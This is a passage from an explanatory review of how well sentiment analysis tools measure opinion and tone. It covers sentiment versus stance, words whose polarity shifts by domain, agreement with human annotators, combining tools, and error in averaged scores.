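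Datasets also differ in which of the five they record. The guidelines in *Emotion Ratings* (2021) required annotators to give their own immediate impression and disregard the emotion the author meant to express. *A Study on the Ambiguity in Human Annotation of German Oral History* (2022) warns that the emotion people perceive in an interview may be very different from what the speaker feels. Labels from outside annotators, and the outputs of tools trained on those labels, are therefore only indirect evidence of a writer's feelings.

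These differences are hard to see in product reviews, because a buyer who likes a kettle usually feels pleased, praises it, describes pleasant experiences with it and wants others to buy it. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) traces the field's name to early work on customer reviews. A high score on reviews doesn't show which of the five a tool measures, and the user may only find out when they apply it to texts where the five don't match.

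### Sentiment and stance

The tone of a text and the opinion it expresses differ most often in politics. The political scientists Bestvater and Monroe argue that researchers regularly measure the tone of political texts and report it as opinion. The two can differ because people can express almost any political position by praising one side or attacking the other.

Bestvater and Monroe's first example is a study of 2.5 million tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming US administration. The original researchers used VADER and interpreted positive language as support. Bestvater and Monroe labelled 20,000 of the tweets by hand and trained a classifier to recognise stance. Approval was so common that even a tweet in negative language was more likely to support the march than to oppose it. Many supporters used negative language because they were angry or afraid, so VADER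 understated support for the march.

They then compared several tools on two other collections. In 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump, sentiment and stance had a correlation of 0.51. In tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, both sides were mostly angry and the correlation was only 0.03. The table gives F1 scores. Lexicoder is a word list for political texts, and a support vector machine is an older type of classifier that here used word counts.

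| Tool | Trump: sentiment | Trump: stance | Kavanaugh: sentiment | Kavanaugh: stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicoder | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.79 | near chance |
| VADER | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.75 | near chance |
| Support vector machine trained on sentiment | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.94 | near chance |
| BERT trained on sentiment | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.95 | near chance |
| Support vector machine trained on stance | – | 0.82 | – | 0.94 |
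| BERT trained on stance | – | 0.85 | – | 0.94 |

A better sentiment classifier doesn't solve the problem. BERT was almost perfect at judging the tone of the Kavanaugh tweets, but its labels were almost no help in identifying who supported Kavanaugh. The Trump results are less clear because the researchers inferred sentiment from the question each person was answering (what made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried) and stance from their other survey answers, so some of the texts may not reveal either.

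A little algebra shows how the error affects a comparison between two groups, such as liberals and conservatives. Let s be the share of supporters' posts that are positive in tone, and o the share of opponents' posts that are. If s and o are the same in both groups, then

measured difference = (s − o) × true difference

Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another support a nominee, a difference of 60 points. If 80% of supporters' posts and 20% of opponents' posts are positive, the groups' shares of positive posts differ by 0.6 × 60 = 36 points. If supporters' and opponents' posts are equally negative, the difference is zero. Bestvater and Monroe found a similar result with the Kavanaugh tweets. Conservatives were far more likely than liberals to support him when tweets were labeled by stance, but the relationship between ideology and support disappeared with BERT's sentiment labels.

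Sentiment can substitute for stance when supporters mostly write positively and opponents mostly write negatively, as in reviews. It is also the right measure when a study is about tone itself, such as a study of negativity in campaign advertisements. In other cases, Bestvater and Monroe recommend training a classifier on stance labels, or at least labelling a small sample by hand to check how well a sentiment tool's output matches stance.

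Even perfect sentiment labels may not be enough to tell whether a writer is for or against something. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had people label 4,163 tweets for both sentiment and stance on one of five targets. The researchers then predicted stance from the human sentiment labels, using whichever rule worked best for each target ("positive means for" or "positive means against"). The average of the F1 scores for "for" and "against" was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for always guessing the most common stance and 0.58 for a simple classifier trained on stance. On whether climate change is a real concern, predictions from the sentiment labels scored 0.34, lower than the 0.42 for always guessing the most common stance.

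People often reveal a stance by discussing someone else. Readers can infer from the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" that the writer opposes Donald Trump, although it doesn't mention him. About 27% of the tweets that opposed a target expressed an opinion about something other than that target.

### Ready-made stance tools

The obvious remedy is to use a stance tool instead of a sentiment tool. Sen, Flöck and Wagner (2020), in *On the Reliability and Validity of Detecting Approval of Political Actors*, tested whether this works off the shelf. They used five sets of tweets about seven politicians, including Macron, Putin and Trump, with labels for, against or neither. They also trained simple classifiers on just 195 labelled tweets per politician. These are some of the average macro-F1 scores across the seven:

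| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on 195 tweets per politician | 0.48 |
| VADER | 0.43 |
| TD-LSTM, a tool for sentiment towards a target | 0.36 |
| BERT trained on 195 tweets per politician | 0.33 |
| DSSD, a stance tool | 0.32 |
| Random guessing | 0.31 |
| SVM-SD, a stance tool | 0.27 |

VADER measures sentiment rather than stance, but it still beat the tools designed to measure stance. Those tools had learned the vocabulary of particular targets, and most of these politicians were not among them. Even a tool designed for a particular target could do poorly on other tweets about it. DSSD, which was designed to detect stance towards Trump, scored 0.61 on tweets from the competition it was built for, but between 0.30 and 0.34 on three other sets of tweets about him.

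All these tools date from 2020 or earlier. A prompted model needs no retraining for a new politician, because the user can name the target in the prompt. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that such models are getting better at detecting stance with few or no examples. They can still confuse stance with tone, and might label "The policy is harsh but necessary" as opposition, although the writer supports the policy. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that models relied too much on sentiment when judging stance, and that telling them it was a misleading cue didn't fix the problem. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) mentions another bias, towards or against particular targets. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they may still make some.

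### Words that change polarity

Even when a user only wants to know how a writer evaluates a product, some words, like "unpredictable", count for one product and against another. To tell an "unpredictable plot" from "unpredictable steering", Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, an early paper on classifying reviews, scored two-word phrases instead of single words. The program counted how often a search engine found each phrase near "excellent" and near "poor":

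score = log₂ [hits(phrase near "excellent") × hits("poor") / (hits(phrase near "poor") × hits("excellent"))]

A program scored the phrases in each review and counted a positive average as a recommendation. It was right for 84% of car reviews but only 66% of film reviews. Scoring phrases helps with ambiguous words, but the program still didn't distinguish the pleasantness of a film's events from the quality of the film. One five-star review of *The Matrix* got a negative average. Its phrase "more evil" scored −4.4, even though the reviewer loved how evil the character seemed. Adding a constant to every film review's score didn't help, probably because bad reviews also mention pleasant scenes.

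Polarity also differs between communities on the same website. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, built a separate word list for each of the 250 largest communities on Reddit. Their program linked words used in similar contexts within a community, then followed random paths through these links from ten positive words, such as "awesome", and ten negative ones, such as "awful". Words reached more often from the positive words got higher scores. "Soft" was negative in a sports community but positive in one about women's perspectives, while "crazy" and "insane" were negative only in the second.

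Using the same method, the researchers estimated that more than 5% of clearly positive or negative English words had switched polarity in 150 years. "Pathetic", for example, once had a meaning closer to "passionate". These figures are approximate because the method makes mistakes. When the researchers used it on a historical collection of similar size to reproduce an existing polarity list, its macro-F1 for positive, neutral and negative words was only 0.53.

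In *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020) developed a way to find words whose polarity changes with the domain automatically and correct their scores. These corrections matter most for words that are common in the new domain, as research on company reports shows.

### "Negative" words in company reports

Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, counted the General Inquirer's negative words in 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability", made up 73.8% of the count. "Vice" was also on the list, but in the reports it usually referred to a vice-president.

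This percentage is a share of word occurrences, not of entries in the list. Seven words ("tax", "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") made up over a quarter of all occurrences, and only "loss" is negative in finance. So a mostly sensible list can still produce mostly wrong matches if a few unsuitable entries are very common in the new domain. The percentage also depends on Loughran and McDonald's judgement of which words are negative in finance.

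Some of the errors were systematic. "Mine" accounted for over a quarter of the negative words in one mining company's 1999 report, and "cancer" was among the most common in drug companies' reports. A researcher who used this list to compare companies' tone would partly be comparing their industries.

Loughran and McDonald made a new list of 2,337 negative words, about half of which were also on the old one. Companies whose reports contained more words from the new list tended to have lower stock returns in the days after filing, but the correlation was very weak (−0.021). There was no such pattern for words from the old list.

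They also found a partial remedy that requires no new list. It gives each word in a report the weight

weight = (1 + log count) / (1 + log average count) × log(N / n)

Here "count" is how often the word occurs in the report, "average count" is the average for all words in that report, N is the number of reports, and n is the number that contain the word. If a word appears in 90% of reports, the last factor is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, so words like "tax" lose most of their influence. With this weighting, the two lists generally gave similar results. But the weighting also reduces the influence of "loss", which appears in over 90% of the reports and is a genuine sign of trouble.

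A specialised word list can also fail outside its own domain. Terblanche and Marivate (2021), in *Loughran McDonald-SA-2020 Sentiment Word List*, found words from the financial lists in only 37% of headlines from 808 South African financial articles. Many headlines would contain no listed word anyway because they are short. Spelling may also have contributed, since the general dictionary behind the lists excludes British English, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024).

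### When the words are right but the sentence is not

A tool can also score every word correctly and still misjudge a sentence. Irony is the best-known cause, but negation, comparison, mixed opinions and implicit evaluation are also common.

Companies often report bad news by negating positive words, as in "did not benefit". Word lists with no rule for negation and classifiers that only count single words misclassify such phrases. Loughran and McDonald check for a negation in the three words before a positive word but not before a negative one, so "The company faces no litigation" still counts as negative. Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models take word order into account and usually handle such short negations correctly.

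"The bus is better than the train" favours the bus. A word list detects "better" and returns "positive", whether the user is interested in the bus or the train. Any tool that gives one label per text has the same problem, however well it interprets the sentence. The user needs a tool that accepts a target, such as a language model prompted with "What does the writer think of the train?" Even then, the answer may be unclear, because the writer might like both.

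A simple word-list method would label "The food was superb but the service was awful" neutral, because the positive and negative words roughly cancel out. VADER gives more weight to whatever follows "but", so swapping the two halves could change the label without changing either opinion. A fine-tuned classifier that can only answer positive, negative or neutral cannot label the review correctly. A prompted model can report both opinions, but only if the prompt allows it.

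Mohammad's 2020 survey gives an example of implicit evaluation: "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off". The writer is clearly fed up, but no word is openly negative, so a sentiment word list gives the sentence no score. Models trained on large amounts of text are more likely to recognise the feeling, though the labelled examples they learn from may be wrong. *BHAAV* (2019), a collection of Hindi stories, reports that its annotators marked some implicit emotions as neutral.

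Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* that literary writers often evoke feelings by describing objects and situations instead of using emotional words. They cite an earlier test of a model trained on tweets, whose scores matched people's ratings most closely on Facebook posts, less closely on prose and least closely on poetry.

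### What "neutral" means

Neutral is often the most common label in everyday text, and it can mean at least three things. The writer may have no opinion, may have a balanced one, or may have given too little evidence for anyone to tell.

For stance, Mohammad and colleagues initially let annotators say either that the writer was neutral towards the target or that the tweet gave no clue. Fewer than 1% of the tweets were neutral, like one that credited Hillary Clinton with "some strengths and some weaknesses". The researchers merged the two answers into "neither", which made up about a quarter of the final dataset. Interpreting "neither" as moderate opinion would therefore be wrong for nearly all of those tweets. For sentiment, they put tweets that mixed positive and negative language in the same category as tweets that contained neither kind.

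The boundary between neutral and negative also depends on whether developers decide in advance to label the writer's feelings or the events described. "The war has created millions of refugees" describes something terrible without revealing how the writer feels, so a dataset about the writer's feelings could label it neutral, while one about events should label it negative. Even apparently plain sentences can be hard to label. The guidelines in *Emotion Ratings* give "The elections are over" as an example of a neutral sentence, but many readers would feel relief or disappointment.

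A tool can stop detecting neutral text when the meaning of "neutral" changes. DSSD did well on the competition tweets, where nearly all the tweets labelled "none" didn't mention Trump by name. In two of the other sets, nearly every tweet named him, and "none" meant that the writer took no side. About a fifth of the tweets in those two sets were neutral, but in Sen and colleagues' results DSSD chose "none" for only one tweet out of roughly 2,550. It had apparently learned to use "none" for tweets that weren't about Trump.

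Tools also differ in how they arrive at "neutral". A word list gives a score near zero if the text contains none of the listed words, if positive and negative words cancel out, or if the words are weak. A classifier outputs "neutral" when that label has the highest probability. This probability measures confidence rather than strength of sentiment, so a classifier may give "It's quite nice" a 99% probability of being positive, although the praise is mild. Researchers nevertheless often convert these probabilities into scores from −1 to 1. Lyngbaek and colleagues found that such scores clustered around −1, 0 and 1, while people's ratings were spread more evenly.

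Mohammad's 2016 guide suggests separate answers for mixed feelings and for cases where the text gives no indication. It also distinguishes a target with good and bad aspects from one that some large groups of people love and others hate. More options make annotation slower and harder, but anyone who needs a single neutral class can merge the options later. If a dataset has only one neutral class, separating these cases requires labelling the texts again.

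### When readers disagree

People often disagree about sentiment even when they have clear instructions. In a trial for *Emotion Ratings*, annotators only had to say whether each of 70 sentences was emotional or neutral, yet chance-corrected agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. In EmoBank, a collection of sentences from letters, blogs, news and other sources, ten people rated how positive or negative each sentence was, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.34.

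Mohammad's guide deals with this by having annotators choose the answer that most people would agree with. They should also judge the language and not the opinion, so "Evolution makes no sense" is negative whether or not they believe in evolution. These rules make a single label easier to defend because annotators judge common usage instead of their personal reactions.

There are good reasons to want a single label. Accuracy and F1 in their usual form require one correct answer per text, and a company counting complaints has to decide whether each message is a complaint. Some disagreement is also just error, because annotators get tired, misread a post or don't know who it is about. A majority vote removes many of these mistakes, and an average can be fairly reliable even when individual ratings are not.

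However, the usual procedure also removes difficult texts. Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight people judge the stance of most tweets and kept only the tweets on which at least 60% agreed. This removed 28% of the tweets and raised average agreement from 73% to 82%. A tool's score on the remaining tweets probably overstates how well it would do on the full set. If it labelled 80% of the remaining tweets correctly but matched the most common answer on only half of the removed ones, its overall score would be about 72%. A user applying the tool to a forum can't remove the disputed posts, because nobody has labelled the posts.

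Kenyon-Dean (2018) argues for keeping such texts. The paper presents over 7,000 tweets, each labelled by five people, and attributes much of the disagreement to tweets that don't fit the usual categories rather than to poor annotators. It proposes an extra label, "complicated", so that tools can learn to recognise these tweets and researchers can see how tools would perform in the real world. The new label shares a weakness with "neutral", since it could combine mixed opinions, missing context and careless annotation. Keeping each person's answer avoids this. A majority vote gives the same label to a post that all ten readers find positive and one that six find positive and four find negative, but the individual answers show the difference.

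Which approach is better depends on which of the five things the label should record. A writer's feeling or stance is a fact about one person, so when annotators disagree about it, at least some of them are wrong. The split between them roughly indicates how uncertain the label is. If the label records readers' reactions, supporters of rival teams can all be right about how a post makes them feel, and a single label would discard half of what the researcher wanted to measure. Publishing every annotator's answer takes little extra work once the annotation is done, and anyone who needs a single label can still calculate it.

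## How well sentiment tools agree with people and with one another

People often disagree about sentiment, so a fair test compares how well a tool agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. Ready-made tools usually do much worse than people on this test, even on carefully edited text.

### Dutch economic news

Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020), in *What's the Tone?*, tested tools on economic news that ten Dutch newspapers and five websites published between February and July 2015. They expected the economy to be an easy subject because nearly everyone regards rising unemployment as bad and rising incomes as good. A team of 22 students judged what 4,640 headlines and 1,426 full articles implied about the economy. Agreement between the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 for headlines and 0.69 for articles. The researchers left out headlines that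 weren't about the economy and articles that didn't evaluate it, which made the test easier.

The table gives each tool's alpha with the students. The last two rows are simple lists that earlier researchers had used for economic news.

| Tool | Origin of its word scores | Headlines | Full articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | Translation of an English list for psychological research | 0.23 | 0.35 |
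| Polyglot | English scores passed on to Dutch words through translations and synonyms | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| DANEW | Ratings of 4,300 single words by 224 students | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| SentiStrength | Translation of a tool for short social media comments | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Pattern | 14,000 online book reviews | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 65 words about hope and fear | Chosen for economic news | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| "Recession" alone | – | −0.01 | −0.02 |

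The usual minimum alpha for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. The tools also agreed poorly with each other. The highest alpha between any two was 0.34 on headlines and 0.36 on articles. Between SentiStrength and Pattern it was 0.09 on headlines and 0.07 on articles, so two researchers who each chose one of these tools would be measuring almost unrelated things.

The tools also made different kinds of mistakes. LIWC labelled 81% of the headlines neutral, compared with the students' 43%. Its negative labels were right 62% of the time, but it found only 19% of the negative headlines. Polyglot found 37% of them, but its negative labels were right only 48% of the time. Some of this depends on the researchers' cut-offs, which counted any score within half a standard deviation of a tool's average as neutral. But the cut-offs are probably not the main problem, because no tool's scores correlated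 above 0.37 with the students' judgements of individual texts.

A likely cause of these results is that the students evaluated a target while the tools measured general tone, a distinction made in the previous section. The students looked for an assessment of the economy, which might take up one sentence of a long article, while the tools scored every word they recognised. Spelling mistakes and slang can't explain the results, because journalists and editors had checked the texts.

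On full articles, the 65-word list did about as well as Polyglot, which covers the 100,000 most frequent words in a language. A larger list matches more opinion words, but many of them have nothing to do with the economy. The short list failed on headlines because few of them contained any of its words. "Recession" appeared in only six headlines, and the students thought only two of those were negative. Boukes and colleagues point out that an article announcing the end of a recession also contains the word.

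*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared a wider range of methods on Dutch economic headlines. Trained coders and crowd coders (people recruited in large numbers to label a few texts each) did best. Machine learning, especially deep learning, came next, and no word list came close to acceptable validity. The crowd coders' success suggests that the headlines were clear enough for ordinary readers, so the word lists must have missed information in the headlines, some of which machine learning recovered.

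### Software developers' comments

Researchers who study software teams often use sentiment tools to find out how developers feel. *On Negative Results when using Sentiment Analysis Tools for Software Engineering Research* (Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) tested four general-purpose tools on developers' comments. Four people had labelled 392 comments with emotions, and the study kept the 265 on which at least three of them gave compatible answers. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. The study treated confusing positive with negative as twice as serious as confusing either with neutral.

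Kappas between the tools and people ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. Kappas between pairs of tools ranged from −0.14, which is worse than chance, to 0.25. The researchers had already removed the third of comments on which people disagreed, so these results are for the easier comments.

One developer described a memory leak, reported that the latest code had fixed it, and ended with "Thanks!" All four people labelled the comment "love". SentiStrength classified it as neutral and the other three tools classified it as negative, probably because most of the comment describes the fault. Technical terms also cause errors. "Committed your patch" only means that someone has added a correction to the code, but both "commit" and "patch" have emotional meanings in general word lists.

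Disagreement between tools matters most if it changes a study's conclusions. Jongeling and colleagues tested this with SentiStrength and a classifier built with the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), which is different from the toolkit's version of VADER. They used each tool to study whether developers deal with positive, neutral or negative messages faster. On about 366,000 problem reports for Gnome, a free desktop system, the tools led to opposite conclusions. Reports that the NLTK classifier labelled positive took longer to resolve than those it labelled negative, while SentiStrength's labels gave the reverse result.

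Both results were highly significant. With so many reports, however, even a small difference is significant, and a significance test can't distinguish a real difference from one caused by a tool's errors. The tools also classified the reports very differently. NLTK labelled 20,380 positive and SentiStrength 14,507, but only 1,785 were on both lists. Among reports on which the tools agreed, positive and negative reports did not differ significantly.

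Such direct contradictions were rare. The researchers made three comparisons on each of seven sets of texts, 21 in all. The tools led to the same result in 15 comparisons. In five others, only one tool showed a difference, and in the remaining one, on the Gnome reports, the tools led to contradictory results. The choice of tool therefore affected more than a quarter of the results.

Jongeling and colleagues also repeated two published studies of GitHub, a site where developers share code. One had used NLTK and found that comments about security were more negative than others. SentiStrength also rated security comments as more negative. Among comments on code changes, NLTK labelled 56% of security comments and 47% of the rest negative, while SentiStrength labelled 33% and 22% negative. The other study had used SentiStrength and found that developers wrote more negative comments on Mondays.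 With NLTK, Monday had the least negative average of the week, but did not differ significantly from the other days.

The security finding probably held with both tools because the difference was large, around ten percentage points with each. The Monday difference was tiny even with SentiStrength, which gave an average of −0.15 for Monday and between −0.07 and −0.12 for the other days, on a scale from −7.5 to 5. But getting the same result with two tools doesn't prove it is correct. Words like "attack" are common in discussions of security and negative in everyday English, so both tools could be wrongly scoring them as negative.

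### Tools built for the field

An obvious remedy is to use tools that researchers have designed for software development, which account for what "commit" and "patch" mean there. *Assessment of off-the-shelf SE-specific sentiment analysis tools* (Novielli, Calefato and colleagues, 2021) tested four of them. Two people labeled 400 GitHub comments and 200 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help, then discussed their disagreements to settle on final labels. The table shows the tools' weighted kappa with those labels, and the two people's kappa with each other before the discussion.

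| | GitHub comments | Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|
| SentiStrength-SE | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Senti4SD | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| DEVA | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| SentiCR (only separates negative from the rest) | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| The two people | 0.54 | 0.45 |

On GitHub comments, the best tool agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. All four tools did worse on Stack Overflow questions, including Senti4SD, which was trained on about 4,000 posts from that site. Length may be part of the reason. The questions averaged 430 characters and the comments 134, and a longer text is more likely to contain both praise and complaint. People also agreed less on the questions, but the drop was much smaller than for the two best tools.

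Novielli and colleagues examined texts that most of the tools got wrong and found that 31% expressed a feeling without any openly emotional word. In one, a developer wrote "Someone should update it..." to complain that nobody had updated a wiki. Adding technical terms to a word list doesn't help with such cases.

All four tools rated security discussions on GitHub as more negative than other discussions. But they labelled different shares of the security-related discussions of code changes as negative, from 25% to 61%. Only SentiCR labelled more than half as negative, so a researcher's conclusion about whether most of these discussions were negative would depend on the tool used.

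A smaller effect depended more on the choice of sentiment tool. An earlier study of 87,373 Stack Overflow questions used SentiStrength and found that both positive and negative language reduced the chance of getting a satisfactory answer. Novielli and colleagues could fully confirm this only with Senti4SD. The earlier study's other main findings, such as the benefit of including code, hardly changed because most didn't depend on a sentiment tool.

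### Combining tools

If different tools make different mistakes, combining them should remove some of the errors. Suppose three tools each choose correctly between two labels for 70% of texts. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Voting would then raise accuracy from 70% to 78%. If the tools all fail on the same texts, it stays at 70%.

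Boukes and colleagues averaged the scores of four tools. On headlines, the average agreed with the students' labels at an alpha of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the best single tool. On full articles it reached 0.32, slightly below LIWC's 0.35. They had left Pattern out of the average because it agreed so poorly with the students' labels. A user without labels couldn't have made that choice, so even these results may be optimistic.

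The most detailed test of voting is by Obaidi, Holm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Combining Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting*. They used five labelled collections of developers' messages and app reviews. When they trained and tested three classifiers on the same collection, voting was one or two percentage points more accurate than the best single classifier on four collections and equally accurate on the fifth.

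They then tested classifiers on collections that none of the classifiers had been trained on. In 20 such tests, the vote beat the best of its three members twice, tied with it five times and did worse 13 times. In the worst case, a classifier trained on GitHub comments labelled 77% of app reviews correctly, while the other two labelled 62% and 35% correctly. The vote scored 52%, which is lower than the 55% it would have scored by labelling every review positive.

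Someone with no labelled texts can't know which of the three classifiers is best, however, so for them it is fairer to compare the vote with one picked at random. Voting does much better on this comparison, with higher accuracy than the average of its members in 19 of the 20 tests. It is therefore a reasonable precaution for a user with no labels, though one who can label a sample will usually do better by finding the best single tool.

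Another approach is to trust labels only where several tools agree. *Investigating the Lack of Consensus Among Sentiment Analysis Tools* recommends this after finding none of seven tools reliable enough to use alone. The resulting labels are more accurate. In Jongeling and colleagues' study, NLTK and SentiStrength agreed on 138 of 262 comments, and their kappa with people on those was 0.65, about twice what either tool achieved on the full set. Novielli and colleagues found that three of their tools agreed on 66% of the GitHub comments, with a kappa of 0.69, but on only 36% of the Stack Overflow questions, with a kappa of 0.60.

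Keeping only the texts on which tools agree leaves a sample that is no longer representative. On the Gnome reports, NLTK labelled 15% negative and SentiStrength 16%. Among the reports on which they agreed, only 6% were negative, because the tools agreed far more often on neutral reports. Nobody labelled these reports by hand, so the true share is unknown, but the filter more than halved the estimate. Selecting texts this way can be useful for finding clear examples of complaints, but it is a poor way to estimate how common complaints are.

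### Commercial services

Commercial sentiment services also disagree with one another. Jung, Salminen and Jansen (2022), in *Engineers, Aware! Commercial Tools Disagree on Social Media Sentiment*, compared services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 5,880 news stories, about 60,000 comments from four social media platforms, and 15,000 film reviews. All four services gave the same label to only 48.1% of the texts.

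Each service also had its own biases, and some of these changed with the type of text. Amazon's overused "neutral" on both the news material and the film reviews. Google's leaned towards positive and negative labels on the news material but towards neutral on the reviews. Correcting Google's labels for the bias seen in film reviews would therefore make its results on news worse.

Such tendencies can be strong enough to identify a tool. *You Shall Know a Tool by the Traces it Leaves* (2024) ran sentiment tools on tweets, Wikipedia articles and news, then trained classifiers to identify each tool from its results. On English texts, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.89. Purely random errors would leave much less of a pattern to recognise.

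### ChatGPT and YouTube comments about opioids

Gandy, Ivanitskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Public Health Discussions on Social Media*, compared sentiment tools, including a large language model, on YouTube comments from 20 CNN and Fox News videos about the US opioid epidemic. A human coder labelled each comment's attitude towards the video or another comment, and a second coder's labels for a sample agreed well with the first's (kappa = 0.73). The researchers dropped neutral and unclear comments, which left 4,871 negative and 662 positive ones. T2D in the table is a paid spreadsheet add-in, and its figures exclude 514 comments it failed to score.

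| Method | Comments labelled negative | Positive comments found | Accuracy | Kappa with the coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 71% | 65% | 74% | 0.25 |
| LIWC | 82% | 44% | 80% | 0.23 |
| T2D | 67% | 72% | 72% | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 98% | 8% | 88% | 0.11 |
| Always answering "negative" | 100% | 0% | 88% | 0 |

ChatGPT had the highest accuracy of the four tools but was no more accurate than a program that called every comment negative. ChatGPT identified only 52 of the 662 positive comments. Many of those it missed described how marijuana or kratom, a plant-based drug, had helped someone stop taking opioids. One commenter recommended marijuana in a comment full of words about drugs and pain, writing that it "helps with Pain very well" and should be legal.

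The way the researchers used ChatGPT may have caused some of these errors. They uploaded the comments as a file with instructions adapted from the human coder's guidelines, and two of their three attempts failed. They suspected that ChatGPT was searching for words that the guidelines listed as positive or negative. It might even have written a keyword-matching program to process the file, which would explain why it did no better than a word list, but the study doesn't show whether it did. Asking ChatGPT about one comment at a time would have been a better test of how well it understood them.

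The human coder also had the advantage of reading the comments in the order people posted them and using transcripts of the videos. "Yes, finally" could be praise or sarcasm depending on the comment it answers, and a tool that receives only those words lacks the context to determine which. The study is good evidence that a natural, if careless-looking, way of using a chatbot can fail badly, but weak evidence about what language models can do, especially those of late 2026, which are far more capable than the one tested.

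### Do errors cancel out in averages?

Many users only want to know about overall trends, such as whether news about the economy became gloomier this month. If a tool's errors on individual articles are random, they largely cancel out in an average over many articles. When the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average of n texts has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With 240 articles, that is about 6% of σ.

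Errors on texts from the same day or source are often related, however. Suppose that the errors on any two of the day's articles have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the error in the average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Even a weak correlation between a sentiment tool's errors on different articles makes the average score much less precise. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1 and 240 articles, the standard error of the average is about 32% of σ, the standard deviation of the error on a single article. This is five times what it would be if the errors were independent. Adding more articles barely helps, because the standard error cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is also about 32% of σ.

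Boukes and colleagues tested the argument by averaging scores over days and weeks. These are the correlations between the tools' averages and the students' averages for full articles:

| Tool | Single articles | Daily averages | Weekly averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 65-word list | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Polyglot | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SentiStrength | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
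| Pattern | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DANEW | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Average of four tools | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Averaging clearly helped LIWC and the 65-word list but did nothing for Pattern or DANEW. The study covered only 22 weeks, so the weekly correlations are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.6 means the tool's averages account for only 36% of the variation in the students' averages.

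Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues show what can go wrong in a much larger study, *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries* (2021). They used eight word lists to calculate 37 scores for 2.2 million *New York Times* articles published between 1980 and 2006. They averaged each score over each day's roughly 240 articles, which should have cancelled out most independent errors. They then tested whether unusually positive or negative news helped to predict unusually high or low approval of the US president over the following weeks, beyond what earlier approval ratings predicted.

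For nine of the 37 scores, the answer was yes at the usual 5% significance level, and for the other 28 it was no. A researcher could therefore have reported either result by choosing a suitable word list. The researchers tested all 37 to show the danger of trying several lists and reporting only the one that "works". Nobody knows the right answer to their question, so the test can't show which scores were wrong.

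Chance alone should produce about two significant results out of 37, so something more systematic was probably involved. One cause was article length. Some scores were raw counts of positive or negative words, and long articles contain more of both. The General Inquirer's positive count correlated at 0.92 with article length and at 0.85 with its negative count. Length alone also predicted presidential approval, perhaps because newspapers write longer articles about important events. When Chan and colleagues divided the affected scores by length, only one remained significant.

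That score came from a list of words about harm, most of which describe war and conflict. It probably measured how much the newspaper was writing about wars, and earlier research had already linked conflicts to changes in presidential approval. Some of the 37 scores, including this one, came from a list designed to study moral language rather than sentiment, so the experiment exaggerates the disagreement among tools designed to measure sentiment. But researchers had already used most of the lists to measure the sentiment of news.

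Changes in topic or length can bias a tool's average scores. During a war, many articles contain "attack" on the same day, so the tool's errors all go in one direction. The same would happen if a group of sarcastic users became more active on a forum, or if a site began to attract longer posts. A constant error is much less harmful. If a tool scores every text too negatively by the same amount, its averages are too low but still rise and fall at the right times.

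However, when a tool outputs labels instead of scores, even constant error rates can distort a trend, as in the earlier example of label shift. With LIWC's error rates in the YouTube study, a fall in the true share of negative comments from 88% to 50% would look like a fall from 82% to 71%. With ChatGPT's error rates, it would look like a fall from 98% to 95%. Collecting more comments would not correct this distortion.

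## Irony and sarcasm

Sarcastic writers mostly use positive words to express a negative attitude, so sarcasm can bias a sentiment tool toward positive scores. If a rail company's passengers become more sarcastic as its trains get later, a tool that scores their words literally may show them getting happier. Correcting this bias requires detecting sarcasm, which is hard for tools and often for people.

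### What counts as irony

Verbal irony is deliberately using words whose literal meaning differs sharply from what the speaker means, and expecting at least some of the audience to notice. Sarcasm usually means irony that mocks or criticises someone, although many people and datasets use the two words interchangeably.

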